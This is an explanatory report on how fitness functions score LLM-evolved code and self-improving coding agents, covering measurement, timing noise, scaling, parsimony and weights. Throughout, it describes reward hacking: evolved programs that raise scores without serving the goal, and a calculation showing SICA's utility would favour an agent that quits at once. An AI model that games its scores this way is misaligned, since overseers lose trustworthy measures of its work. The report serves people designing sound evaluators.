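# Fitness functions for evolving AI code: how performance, efficiency and penalty terms are weighted, and why the search exploits them

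## How code is evolved against a score

A fitness function is a formula that gives a computer program a numerical score based on its measured behaviour, so that a machine can rank versions of the program without a person reading them. The term comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that borrows variation and selection from biology. Since the early 2020s, researchers have combined fitness functions with large language models. The model generates changes to a piece of code, the fitness function scores each changed version, and the better-scoring versions are changed again. Google has used this method on its data centres and chip designs, mathematicians have used it on open problems, and several research groups now use it on the code of AI agents.

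People write the scoring formula before the search begins, and the search then runs largely unattended, so the results depend heavily on what the formula contains. It typically rewards performance and subtracts points for running time or cost, with a further deduction when a program breaks a rule. Weights set how much each quantity counts relative to the others.

### The loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper on Google DeepMind's system of that name, gives the procedure in six lines of pseudocode. The system keeps a database of programs and their scores. It draws a parent program from the database, plus a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. The language model replies with passages to cut and the code to replace them. Applying those edits to the parent produces a new version, the candidate. The evaluator is the code that runs the candidate,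 measures it, computes its fitness and returns the scores. The system then adds the candidate and its scores to the database and repeats the loop.

Take a sorting routine as an example, with invented timings. The people running the search want a function that accepts any list of numbers and quickly returns the same numbers in ascending order. Their evaluator feeds each candidate 20 shuffled lists of 1,000 numbers, counts the outputs that are in ascending order, and times the whole run. The fitness function is:

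fitness = outputs in order − seconds used

The search starts from bubble sort, a textbook method that repeatedly passes through a list and swaps adjacent items that are out of order.

| Round | Candidate | Outputs in order | Seconds | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Bubble sort | 20 | 1.60 | 18.40 |
| 1 | Bubble sort that stops after a sweep without swaps | 20 | 1.55 | 18.45 |
| 1 | Insertion sort | 20 | 0.60 | 19.40 |
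| 1 | Insertion sort with a wrong index, which crashes at once | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Insertion sort with a faster search for each number's place | 20 | 0.25 | 19.75 |
| 2 | Merge sort | 20 | 0.05 | 19.95 |
| 2 | Merge sort with a faulty merge step | 20 | 0.02 | 19.98 |

In the first round the model offers three edits. The best is insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those before it. The second round builds on that edit. The model twice tries merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges the two. The second attempt has a bug in the merge step, which stops as soon as one half runs out and discards the rest of the other. Merging two single numbers therefore leaves only the smaller one, and the same happens at every level above, so the routine always returns a list of one number. Such a list is always in ascending order,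 so the evaluator counts 20 out of 20. The faulty routine also does less work than the correct one, so it ranks first.

If the search keeps only its highest-scoring candidate, round three starts from the faulty routine. A function that immediately returns an empty list would score even better, and a real program-repair tool once produced one.

The intended objective is what the people running the search want from the code, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the sorting example, they want code that quickly returns the same numbers in order for any list. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective. "Outputs in order" was the proxy for correct sorting, and seconds on 20 lists was the proxy for speed in general. An exploit, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, is a way of raising the fitness score without serving the intended objective.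 It doesn't require any intent to deceive. Dropping the end of a list is an ordinary programming error, and the program that did so was selected because it scored highest.

It also helps to distinguish the fitness function from the evaluator, because either can be at fault while the other is sound. In the sorting task, "correctly sorted lists minus seconds" is a reasonable formula, but the code that decided what counted as sorted was faulty. Some writers use one name for both. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, calls the evaluator the "fitness function". It also reports a similar problem with evaluators, which it calls a "cheating phenomenon". One source was evaluators that tested a condition such as positivity only at separate points, when the mathematics required it everywhere.

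### From random edits to agents that edit themselves

Evolving code against a score is a much older idea than language models. Alan Turing suggested something like it in 1950, and around 1990 the computer scientist John Koza turned it into a working method called genetic programming. A run starts with a population of random programs, usually small expression trees. The system runs each program, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and breeds new programs from the better ones. Crossover replaces a random part of one parent with a random part of another, and mutation replaces a random part with new random code. Selection can work even when every program is bad, as long as some are less bad than others. For example, suppose the target is the curve x² + x + 1 between −1 and 1, and programs are scored by their summed error at 21 points. A random program that computes x + 1 has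 an error of 7.7, and one that returns the constant 2 has an error of 17.98. Both are wrong, but the first is more likely to be selected for breeding.

In genetic programming, people design the edit operations by hand. Novikov and colleagues point out that such operations are hard to design and can miss important features of a problem. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) replaced these operations with a language model. Such models learn from code that includes records of successive changes, so they can approximate the change a human programmer would likely make next. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs, each of which outputs a simulated walking robot.

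*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that applied the method to open mathematical problems. FunSearch evolves a single function, inside a fixed program skeleton, against a single score. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, sorted by score and labelled v0 and v1, and the model writes the next version. A full experiment takes on the order of a million samples. One target was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a grid with three positions along each dimension. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, in only 4 of 140 runs.

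FunSearch also has an explicit rule for how hard to favour high scores. It groups programs with identical results and picks group *i* as the source of the next parent with probability

P(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where s(i) is the group's score, the sum runs over all groups, and T is a "temperature" that the system lowers and resets as the population grows. At T = 1, a group one point ahead of another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply the parent. At T = 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely. The general name for this is selection pressure: how strongly a search favours high scores. It rises, too, when the search tries more candidates or keeps fewer of them.

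AlphaEvolve relaxed almost every limit of FunSearch, which evolved 10 to 20 lines of Python and needed an evaluation that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files, with hundreds of lines in any language, and its evaluations can run for hours on specialised chips. It needs thousands of model samples, where FunSearch needed millions. Users supply a function, `evaluate`, that returns one or more numbers for the system to maximise. For a search for large graphs with some property, the function runs the candidate, checks that its graph has the property, and returns the graph's size. The results include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on the previous best of 49, and a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The most important change for this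 report is the move from one metric to several, because someone then has to decide how to combine them.

In the newest branch of this work, coding agents rewrite their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from one coding agent, meaning a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions. The agent could rewrite the surrounding code but not the model. Each new agent was then scored on a coding benchmark. Agents with high scores and few offspring were the most likely to make the next edit, whereas the system in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) always picks the best-scoring agent so far. After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. Zhang and colleagues say they assume that a higher benchmark score indicates a better coder, and that a better coder is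 better at improving itself. The score is therefore a proxy for the intended objective, and the link between the two matters more than in the sorting example because an agent that scores well for the wrong reason goes on to write its successors.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) lists half a dozen successors to this system and calls their shared pattern "evaluate-and-select". The paper's starting agent solved 60.0% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised that to 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by how well its descendants do, reached 88.3%.

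### What steers the search besides the score

Selection acts on the score. If no term in the fitness function measures readability, then readability cannot make one candidate beat another, and the same holds for safety on unusual inputs or for anything else the authors care about and left out. Such qualities can still get into the code, because the language model decides what to propose, and the model brings habits from its training and responds to its prompt. (System designers can also build a preference into the sampling rule. FunSearch favours shorter programs when it draws parents, although length is no part of its score.)

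The model's habits matter a lot. Romera-Paredes and colleagues observed that FunSearch's programs tend to be readable, which they credit partly to a model that learned from human code and writes code with similar traits. Ren and colleagues provide stronger evidence with their method ELITE, which evolves an agent without using task scores. The model implements several improvements separately, reads the results, and merges those that fit together, while fixed checks confirm only that the code compiles, loads and keeps its required interfaces. The final agent solved 85.6% of the 60 tasks, within two tasks (each worth 1.7 percentage points) of both score-driven systems. In that setting, at least, the model's own judgement of what makes a good coding agent supplied most of the improvement. The checks were also necessary, since performance collapsed without them.

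A language model's habits are a poor substitute for a missing term in the score, because they favour familiar code whether or not it suits the task. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models edit a small program that steered an agent around a grid. Each chain ran for 300 edits, and every valid edit was accepted, so no score affected the results. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the edits led back to a structure that had already appeared, with only details such as "left" or "right" changed. Random edits, as used in genetic programming, caused no comparable narrowing. This shows that the models favour familiar structures even without selection. However, the experiment used a deliberately tiny language and compared the programs' form rather than their behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how fast a large codebase would narrow.

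The prompt also influences the search, and small additions can have large effects. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a type of point set in a finite q × q grid. Without hints, it found sets that leave out on the order of q log q points. When they repeated the experiment and told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) points, a far larger number, was possible, it immediately found constructions of that order. They also report that subject experts always got better results than other users.

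However, a request in a prompt affects only which programs the model proposes. If a user asks for simple code but a convoluted candidate scores higher, the search keeps the convoluted one. AlphaEvolve therefore lets users include a property such as simplicity in the fitness function by having a separate language model grade it and adding the grade to the scores. AlphaEvolve's prompts can also include earlier programs with their results, which shows the model which scores the search is trying to raise.

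### Picking the best of many independent attempts

Drawing many independent programs from a model and keeping the highest scorer also exerts selection pressure, even without generations. How much evolution adds is in dispute. When Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit the same initial program repeatedly, without building on earlier successes, results were clearly worse on both problems they tested. In October 2026 Oved, Pony and colleagues objected in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that many such comparisons count candidates but ignore how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) each one uses. An evolutionary prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive, so one candidate used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample.

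A replay of 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks, compared evolution with independent sampling using equal numbers of tokens. Evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of method and task, including one where it at best tied. In the other three it won by 23% to 28%, all on a single geometry problem where further edits keep improving a good program. These margins are lower bounds, because the comparison had to stop while the evolutionary runs were still improving and independent sampling had mostly levelled off. The value of evolution seems to depend more on the task than on the choice of evolutionary method.

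To get those figures, Oved and colleagues first had to remove exploits. On a task that scores how fast a schedule processes 300 transactions, one evolutionary method appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of five, but its winning program had scheduled only 3 of the 300. When they counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the advantage fell to 2%. Evolutionary search can spread an exploit because it builds new programs from high-scoring ones, while independent sampling does not build on the programs it finds. In the worst run on this task, the 69 top-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

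## What goes into the formula: measuring performance and efficiency

Most fitness functions for code are weighted sums of measurements. In its documentation for AlphaEvolve users, Google Cloud recommends this form:

F = w1·A − w2·L − w3·M

Here A is a measure of performance such as accuracy, L is latency (how long the program takes to respond), M is the memory it uses, and w1, w2 and w3 are the weights. AlphaEvolve always searches for the highest score, so quantities that should be small have a minus sign. Other systems use terms suited to their subject. *Verilog-Evolve* (2026) describes a system that writes chip designs in the language Verilog. Its formula adds four weighted measurements of a design to two terms for failed checks.

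### Measuring performance

For ordinary software, the evaluator can run tests and count how many the candidate passes. For a route plan or a mathematical construction, it can calculate quality directly from the output, such as the total length of the route. If real conditions are impractical to reproduce, the evaluator can replay recorded ones in a simulator. If the candidate trains a predictive model, the evaluator can score that model on data it wasn't trained on.

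Some goals, such as the clarity of a chart, have no obvious formula. In its documentation, Google Cloud suggests showing an expert pairs of outputs, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a logistic regression (a statistical formula for yes-or-no choices) to the answers. The fitted formula serves as the score. Google Cloud advises against using a language model's grades directly, because they are slow and noisy and a search soon finds ways to exploit them. AlphaEvolve does accept such grades, though, as with the simplicity grade described earlier.

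### Measuring time, memory and money

The evaluator measures time and memory by running the candidate on the kind of hardware it is meant for. Time doesn't always need a separate term. In their mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues gave each evolved search program a fixed amount of time and scored it on the best construction it found in that time. A faster program can try more constructions, so speed affects the score only by improving the result.

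A candidate's cost in money is usually a count multiplied by a price. For an agent that calls a language model, the count is the number of tokens. An agent that uses 200,000 tokens per task, at a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, costs $1 per task. The cost of the search itself is separate. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), where a language model evolved control programs in simulation, calls to the model took up most of the budget and running the candidates cost almost nothing.

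### Timing noise

Running time is much harder to measure reliably than the number of tests passed. The same program on the same machine takes a different time on each run, because the operating system interrupts it, other programs compete for the processor, and its data may or may not already be in fast memory. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023) timed 500 pairs of identical programs to measure this effect. Each pair should have shown a speedup of exactly 1, but some showed 1.91, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

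Chambon and colleagues trained language models to write faster code by rewarding speed, so their reward had the same role as a fitness function. They also ranked programs by speed against a fixed set of human solutions. When they timed unchanged code on machines busy with training, its place in the ranking moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. They solved this by timing programs on separate, isolated machines.

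Selection makes noise more harmful, because a search that keeps the best of many scores tends to keep the luckiest. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true running time of 100 ms, and the timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 ms. If the evaluator times each candidate once, the fastest will appear to take about 87 ms. If it averages 30 runs of each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.9 ms and the fastest will appear to take about 98 ms. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports this effect in a search over pipelines of small language models that write code, where the noise came from the models' random output. The search scored each pipeline once, and re-testing with an average of five runs gave scores 5–7% lower. The pipeline that did best on re-testing didn't come from the search run with the highest score. The paper recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate.

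Conventions for repeating a timing vary. *FasterPy* (2025) runs each test case four times and averages the last three. *Lessons Learned* (2025) uses a tool that varies the number of repeats with the program's running time and variance, since programs that finish very quickly give the noisiest results. Google Cloud recommends a warm-up followed by the best of several timings, which makes sense because interference usually slows a program down. Performance engineers commonly ask for at least 30 runs, but few searches can run every candidate that many times. Google Cloud asks users to keep each evaluation to about ten minutes, and notes that many projects use a quick measurement to guide the search and a slower one to confirm the winners.

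Another option is to remove the randomness. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* replaced real timings with gem5, a program that simulates a processor in detail and always gives the same time for the same deterministic program. Those times are only as realistic as the simulated processor. When candidates face random scenarios, the evaluator can fix the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random sequence. Every candidate then faces the same scenarios and gets the same score each time it is tested. A candidate may still score well because it happens to suit those scenarios, so winners need testing on others.

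### Inputs that are too small or too few

Precise timing helps little if the test inputs are too small. On large enough inputs, a method whose work grows with the square of the input size will beat one whose work grows with the cube, but on four items both finish within microseconds. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, checked 1,538 tasks from four code-performance benchmarks. Each task comes with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran both 30 times, and the "faster" program was significantly faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.11%.

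They then read 308 of the other tasks. In 99 of them, the supposedly faster program contained no meaningful improvement; one had only reordered some conditions. In the remaining 209, the improvement looked real, but the benchmark's inputs didn't trigger it. When Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests, about a quarter of the 1,345 tasks they retried showed a significant difference. Many of the original inputs came from benchmarks that test only correctness, so an evolutionary search that reuses an existing test suite for timing could easily have the same problem.

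Chambon and colleagues ran into timing noise in training. Their original tests took 0.088 seconds on average, so disturbances of a few hundredths of a second could decide which program looked faster. With those tests, adding running time to the reward improved results by at most 5%. Larger tests, isolated timing and a redesigned reward together had a much bigger effect. For one model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the faster half of the human ranking rose from 30.7% to 50.4%.

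The number of problems matters too, especially when candidates are agents whose answers vary from run to run. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. They estimate that repeating the runs, however many times, could narrow the confidence intervals by at most 23% compared with running each problem once, and by at most 14% for the median model. The rest of the uncertainty came from having only 99 problems.

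The scores of finished searches are also noisy. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up whole applications, rescored the same final programs and found a measurement uncertainty of about 1.5 points in a single run's score. Separate runs of the same agent varied more, with standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.4 points, so a gap of a few points between two single runs is not enough to rank two agents.

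### Putting the terms on one scale

Accurate measurements can still produce a bad ranking if their units don't match. One example in Google Cloud's documentation has an accuracy of 0.95 and a latency of 120 ms. The table compares it with an invented alternative that is nearly always wrong but 2 ms faster, and with an invented starting program. All weights are 1.

| Program | Accuracy | Latency | Unscaled score | Score after dividing by starting values |
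|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.50 | 100 ms | −99.50 | 0.00 |
| Accurate candidate | 0.95 | 120 ms | −119.05 | 0.70 |
| Inaccurate candidate | 0.10 | 118 ms | −117.90 | −0.98 |

Without scaling, the inaccurate candidate beats the accurate one. Accuracy can differ by at most 1, and each millisecond of latency also counts as 1, so latency almost entirely determines the ranking. If the evaluator had recorded latency in seconds, the accurate candidate would have won by 0.83 to −0.02. The ranking therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

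Google Cloud recommends dividing each measurement by its value for the starting program before applying the weights. The accurate candidate then scores 0.95/0.50 − 120/100 = 0.70, and the inaccurate one scores 0.10/0.50 − 118/100 = −0.98. This removes the units, but the starting program now affects how much each term counts. If its accuracy had been 0.05, the accurate candidate's accuracy term would have been 19 instead of 1.9, and latency would hardly have mattered. The method doesn't work if a starting value is zero. Even with sensible scaling, someone still has to decide how much accuracy a given amount of time is worth, which the next section covers.

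Instead of dividing running times, Chambon and colleagues rank them. They convert each time into a percentile among human solutions to the same problem, which puts easy and hard problems on the same scale. They compared 17 ways of doing this under repeated noisy measurement. Scores from the version they chose varied by about 3 percentage points between measurements and differed by 47 points between strong and weak solutions. The method requires human solutions with known running times.

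### Why Google Cloud prefers sums to ratios

A ratio such as A/(L·M) seems to avoid the scaling problem, because switching from milliseconds to seconds multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. But Google Cloud calls such ratios "numerically unstable", because a small change in the denominator can change the score a lot.

Suppose the score is accuracy divided by latency in milliseconds, with memory counted as 1 for every candidate. A candidate with an accuracy of 0.90 and a true latency of 1 ms should score 0.90, but a timing error of up to 0.5 ms either way could put its score anywhere from 0.60 to 1.80. At 100 ms, the same error changes the score by about 0.5% at most. If the formula is instead a sum in which latency is divided by a starting value of 100 ms, the error changes the latency term by up to 0.005 at any speed.

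Ratios also put no limit on how much speed can raise the score. A program that answers in 0.1 ms with an accuracy of 0.10 scores 1.0, which beats the 0.95 of a program that takes 1 ms with an accuracy of 0.95. In the scaled sum, greater speed can raise a candidate's score by at most w2 over the starting program's, even if its latency falls to zero.

Despite these problems, ratios are common in work on fast code, where the usual score is the speedup, or the baseline program's time divided by the candidate's. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) warns that noise in the baseline's time can greatly distort this score. Its experiments measure the baseline once in advance and reuse the average for every candidate. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion about ratios, because its score, which compares a model's speedup with a human expert's, varied by less than 0.5% over three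 runs. But that score covers a whole benchmark, and averaging over many tasks cancels much of the noise, whereas an evolutionary search has to rank individual candidates, often on a single task.

The size of the final scores also matters, because they appear in the language model's prompt. The model may not distinguish well between 0.0000001 and 0.00000001, so Google Cloud suggests rescaling scores to a range such as 0 to 100. If the search keeps only the highest-scoring programs, rescaling doesn't change which ones it selects. In FunSearch's selection rule, however, multiplying all scores by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten, which makes selection favor high-scoring programs much more strongly.

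### Partial credit and tie-breakers

A search can't improve candidates if they all have the same score. If a game-playing program scores only by matches won, and every early candidate loses every match, the search has no reason to prefer one that nearly won. Google Cloud recommends adding a finer measurement:

score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

If fitness is the number of matches won plus w times the share of points won, a candidate with 6 wins and 40% of the points scores 6.2 at w = 0.5, while one with 5 wins and 90% scores 5.45. The candidate with more wins ranks higher. At w = 3 the scores are 7.2 and 7.7, so the order reverses, and the search would favour programs that pile up points but lose matches.

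These two candidates swap ranks at w = 2, but Google Cloud's rule is to keep w below 1. The share of points lies between 0 and 1, so the second term can shift the gap between two candidates by at most w. When w is below 1, the term can't outweigh a whole match, so it only breaks ties.

Invalid candidates can also earn partial credit. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find mathematical objects that must satisfy strict conditions, and scored each invalid object by how far it was from satisfying them. According to the paper, designing this score takes the most creativity and expertise, and largely determines whether the system finds anything new.

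### STOKE: wrong bits plus running time

An early formula with both partial credit and a speed term comes from STOKE, a program that searches for faster machine code. In *Stochastic Superoptimization* (2012), Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken define a cost that the search tries to minimise, which amounts to a fitness function with the sign reversed:

cost = correctness cost + speed cost

*Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) writes the same function with an explicit weight on each part. STOKE makes random changes to short, loop-free code. It always accepts a change that lowers the cost, and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which helps it avoid getting stuck.

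The correctness cost is mainly a count of wrong bits. STOKE runs the candidate and the original program on 32 test inputs, compares their outputs bit by bit, and adds a penalty for faults such as illegal memory access. If the count is zero, a theorem prover checks whether the two programs agree on every possible input. If they don't, STOKE adds the input on which they differ to its tests. The prover is used only on candidates that pass all the tests because it can do fewer than 100 checks per second, whereas STOKE can run almost 500,000 tests per second.

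Timing every candidate properly would also take too long, so STOKE estimates speed by adding up the typical delay of each instruction. The estimate can be wrong when the processor executes several instructions at once, so at the end STOKE times the candidates whose score is within 20% of the lowest (lower is better) and returns the fastest. On a multiplication routine from the cryptography library OpenSSL, the result was 1.6 times faster than the output of the standard compiler gcc with full optimisation, and slightly faster than the library's own code, which experts wrote.

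That result depended on how STOKE gave partial credit. The first, strict version compared outputs only in the correct register (a storage slot in the processor). Suppose the right answer is 1111, and a candidate leaves 0000 in the correct register but has 1111 in another one. The strict version counts four wrong bits, the worst possible cost. The revised version adds only a small fixed penalty when the right value is in the wrong register, so this candidate's cost is 1. On the OpenSSL routine, the revised version found a program with zero correctness cost, while the strict version did little better than random search in the same time.

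Partial credit can also mislead the search. For example, if the task is to round the input up to the next power of two, every correct output has exactly one bit set to 1, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test. It scores very well, yet it contains none of the computation that a correct program needs. Schkufza and colleagues point out that the search can't improve it step by step into a correct one.

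### Code length and parsimony pressure

Evolved programs often grow longer without getting better, which researchers in genetic programming call bloat. They have several explanations but no agreed theory. One is that long programs with a given score far outnumber short ones, so a random search finds more of them. Another is that code with no effect protects a program, because offspring keep their parent's score when a random change falls in that code.

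Language models can cause bloat too. In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) evolved code with GPT-5 Mini, with and without length control. To control length, they asked the model for short code and also considered length when choosing which programs survived. They counted lines, excluding blanks and comments, because line counts depend less on how long the variable names are. The best programs had about 50 lines with length control and 124 without, at the same score of 0.85. These are medians of three runs, and the uncontrolled lengths varied widely. Shorter code also made the search cheaper, since model providers charge by the token.

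Code does not always grow during the search, however. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs driven by language models. On mathematical tasks, the best program ended at a median of 1.33 times its starting length. On programming-contest tasks, where the starting programs were already long, length hardly changed. In *Code Evolution for Control*, extending the search from 45 to 200 model calls more than doubled the reward, while the code shrank from 80 lines to 59.

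The simplest remedy is to make length a term in the formula, a method known as parsimony pressure:

adjusted fitness = f − c × length

Here f is the original fitness and c is the weight on length. *Discover Fast Power Allocation Solution for Multi-Target Tracking via AlphaEvolve Evolution* (2026) includes such a term in its search for a formula to divide a radar's power among targets. It also rejects any formula above a size limit before evaluating it.

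If c is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, the search produces tiny, useless ones. Suppose one program passes 90 tests with 50 lines, and another passes 92 with 120 lines. At c = 0.01 the longer program scores higher, 90.8 to 89.5. At c = 0.05 the shorter one does, 87.5 to 86. At c = 2 they score −10 and −148, and both lose to a one-line program that passes no tests and scores −2. The right value of c also differs from problem to problem.

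A refinement from genetic programming recalculates c for every generation:

c = Cov(length, f) / Var(length)

The numerator is the covariance of length and fitness, which is positive when longer programs tend to score higher. The denominator is the variance of length. Their ratio, c, is the slope of a straight line fitted to the population, or the average gain in fitness points per extra line of code. Subtracting c × length from fitness removes exactly that average advantage.

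For three programs with 40, 60 and 80 lines and fitness scores of 70, 80 and 78, the formula gives c = 0.2 and adjusted scores of 62, 68 and 62. The longest program no longer outscores the shortest, but the middle one still ranks first because its original score is higher than expected for its length.

In genetic programming, this method keeps the average program length close to its starting value, with a little drift. The derivation assumes that crossover removes as much code as it inserts, on average, so only selection can change the average length. A language model may add more code than it removes, so programs could keep growing even when selection no longer favours length.

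## What the weights mean and how they can be disputed

Once the terms share a scale, the weights set how much of one quantity the search will give up for more of another. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* is a good place to see this at work, because it publishes both its formula and measurements of 16 successive agents. Its system, SICA, always lets the best agent so far write the next version. "Best" means having the highest utility, the paper's word for fitness:

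U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

The score is the benchmark result, scaled to between 0 and 1. Cost and time are per problem. Since min(1, x) is the smaller of 1 and x, the cost term falls steadily from 0.25 for a free attempt to zero at $10, and the time term falls from 0.25 to zero at 300 seconds. SICA cancels an attempt at 300 seconds and halves its utility, which leaves some credit for work already done.

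### Weights as exchange rates

One percentage point of score adds 0.005 to U. Saving $0.20 adds the same amount, and so does saving 6 seconds. Under this formula, then, a percentage point of score is worth $0.20 or 6 seconds per problem. It follows that a dollar is worth 30 seconds, which prices waiting time at $120 an hour, and that solving a problem instead of failing it is worth $20. As long as no attempt reaches a limit, the whole formula can be rewritten in money:

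U = 1 − 0.025 × (dollars spent + 20 × share of problems failed + 2 × minutes taken)

A reader who sees only 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 is unlikely to guess these prices. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, work in the opposite direction and state the prices first. Their "price of error" is what the organisation using a language model would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and their "price of latency" is what it would pay to get an answer one second sooner. Each answer then has the reward

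reward = −(cost + price of latency × latency + price of error, if the answer is wrong)

SICA's formula ranks agents the same way as this one does with prices of $20 per error and $2 per minute. Those prices would suit neither a hospital taking medical notes nor a shop's search engine. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that for the hospital, an error probably costs more than $100 and a minute of delay perhaps $1. For the search engine, an error might cost only $1, but every tenth of a second matters because slow websites drive customers away.

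### How the weights decide between two agents

SICA tested each agent on four benchmarks: editing files, finding where a name is defined in a codebase, 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 50 contest-style programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table shows three of the later agents.

| Iteration | SWE-bench | Mean of the four benchmarks | Cost | Time | Approximate U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
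| 12 | 44% | 59.25% | $1.58 | 103.9 s | 0.670 |
| 14 | 53% | 62.00% | $2.20 | 117.1 s | 0.657 |
| 15 | 51% | 63.25% | $1.70 | 114.5 s | 0.678 |

The utilities in the last column are approximated from the paper's averages, with the four benchmarks weighted equally. They leave out the halving for timeouts, so SICA's own values may differ.

Iteration 14 solved 53% of its SWE-bench tasks, the highest figure in the run, yet it ranks below iteration 12. Its mean score is 2.75 points higher than iteration 12's, but it cost $0.62 more per problem and took 13.2 seconds longer. Under the exchange rates, the extra cost loses it 3.1 points and the extra time 2.2, for a total loss of 5.3. On these figures, SICA would have chosen iteration 12 to write iteration 15.

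Someone who cares more about solving problems could raise the score weight and split the rest equally between cost and time. Iteration 14 overtakes iteration 12 once the score weight passes about 0.66, which is equivalent to assuming that a failed problem costs more than about $38.50. An engineering manager can judge whether a failed bug fix costs the team more than that, whereas few people have an opinion on whether a weight should be 0.5 or 0.66.

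Averaging the benchmarks also applies weights that don't appear in the formula. If the four benchmarks count equally, a gain of one percentage point on SWE-bench alone raises the average by a quarter of a point, which is worth $0.05. If the score came from SWE-bench only, and costs and times stayed the same, iteration 14 would beat iteration 12 by 0.612 to 0.594, even at the original weight of 0.5.

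*EvoSignal* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two traffic-signal programs, one from a search with default weights and the other from a search with more weight on travel time and queue length. At one location, the second program cut average travel time from 277.74 to 271.85 seconds and the queue from 163.29 to 155.53 vehicles, but raised waiting time from 34.31 to 41.98 seconds. Raising the weights on travel time and queue length reverses the ranking of the two programs.

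Relative to the default program's results, those changes are gains of 2.1% and 4.8% and a loss of 22.4%. If the formula added up weighted percentages, the first two weights would each have to be more than about 3.3 times the third for the second program to score higher. A driver who hates standing still and a city that wants shorter queues could reasonably disagree about that ratio.

Weights also influence which programs the search finds. In *EvoSignal*, the search with more weight on travel time and queues concentrated on programs that did well on those two measures, while the default search reached lower waiting times. Re-ranking SICA's finished agents under new weights therefore doesn't fully show the effect of those weights, since a run with them would have produced different agents. The same weights may also not produce the same trade-off in other traffic scenarios. In one of them, the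 default program was better on all three measures.

### What SICA's formula rewards if taken literally

An agent that exits at once without attempting anything gets a utility of 0.5. Its score is zero, but it spends no money and no time, so it receives the full 0.25 for each. An agent that solves every problem, at $10 and just under 300 seconds each, gets the same utility.

This is a calculation, not behaviour that the paper reports. By the same approximation as before, all 16 agents scored above 0.5, and the lowest, iteration 2, had about 0.56. The margin depended on the choice of benchmarks. The starting agent averaged $1.91 and 130.2 seconds per problem. The penalties for these equal about 31 percentage points of benchmark score, so it had to solve more than 31% of its problems to beat an agent that does nothing. Its mean benchmark score was about 50% across all four benchmarks but 17%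 on SWE-bench. Had SICA used only SWE-bench, with the same average cost and time, the starting agent would have scored 0.43, and an edit that made it quit immediately would have counted as an improvement.

The same calculation applies to each problem. An attempt that will take 200 seconds and $3 uses 48 points' worth of time and money, so it is worth making only if the chance of success is above 48%. An agent that can recognise hard problems should therefore give up on them. Some users may want this, because a tool that fails quickly lets a person take over sooner. But the weights set the odds at which the agent should quit, and whoever chose the weights may never have considered what those odds should be.

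The trade-offs between the terms change abruptly near the time limit. A correct solution that cost $2 and arrived after 299 seconds has a utility of about 0.70. If the agent has written the same solution but is still running at 300 seconds, the utility is 0.35, a drop equivalent to losing 70 points of score. A cancelled attempt can have a utility of at most 0.375, so an agent that does nothing always gets a higher utility than one that runs out of time.

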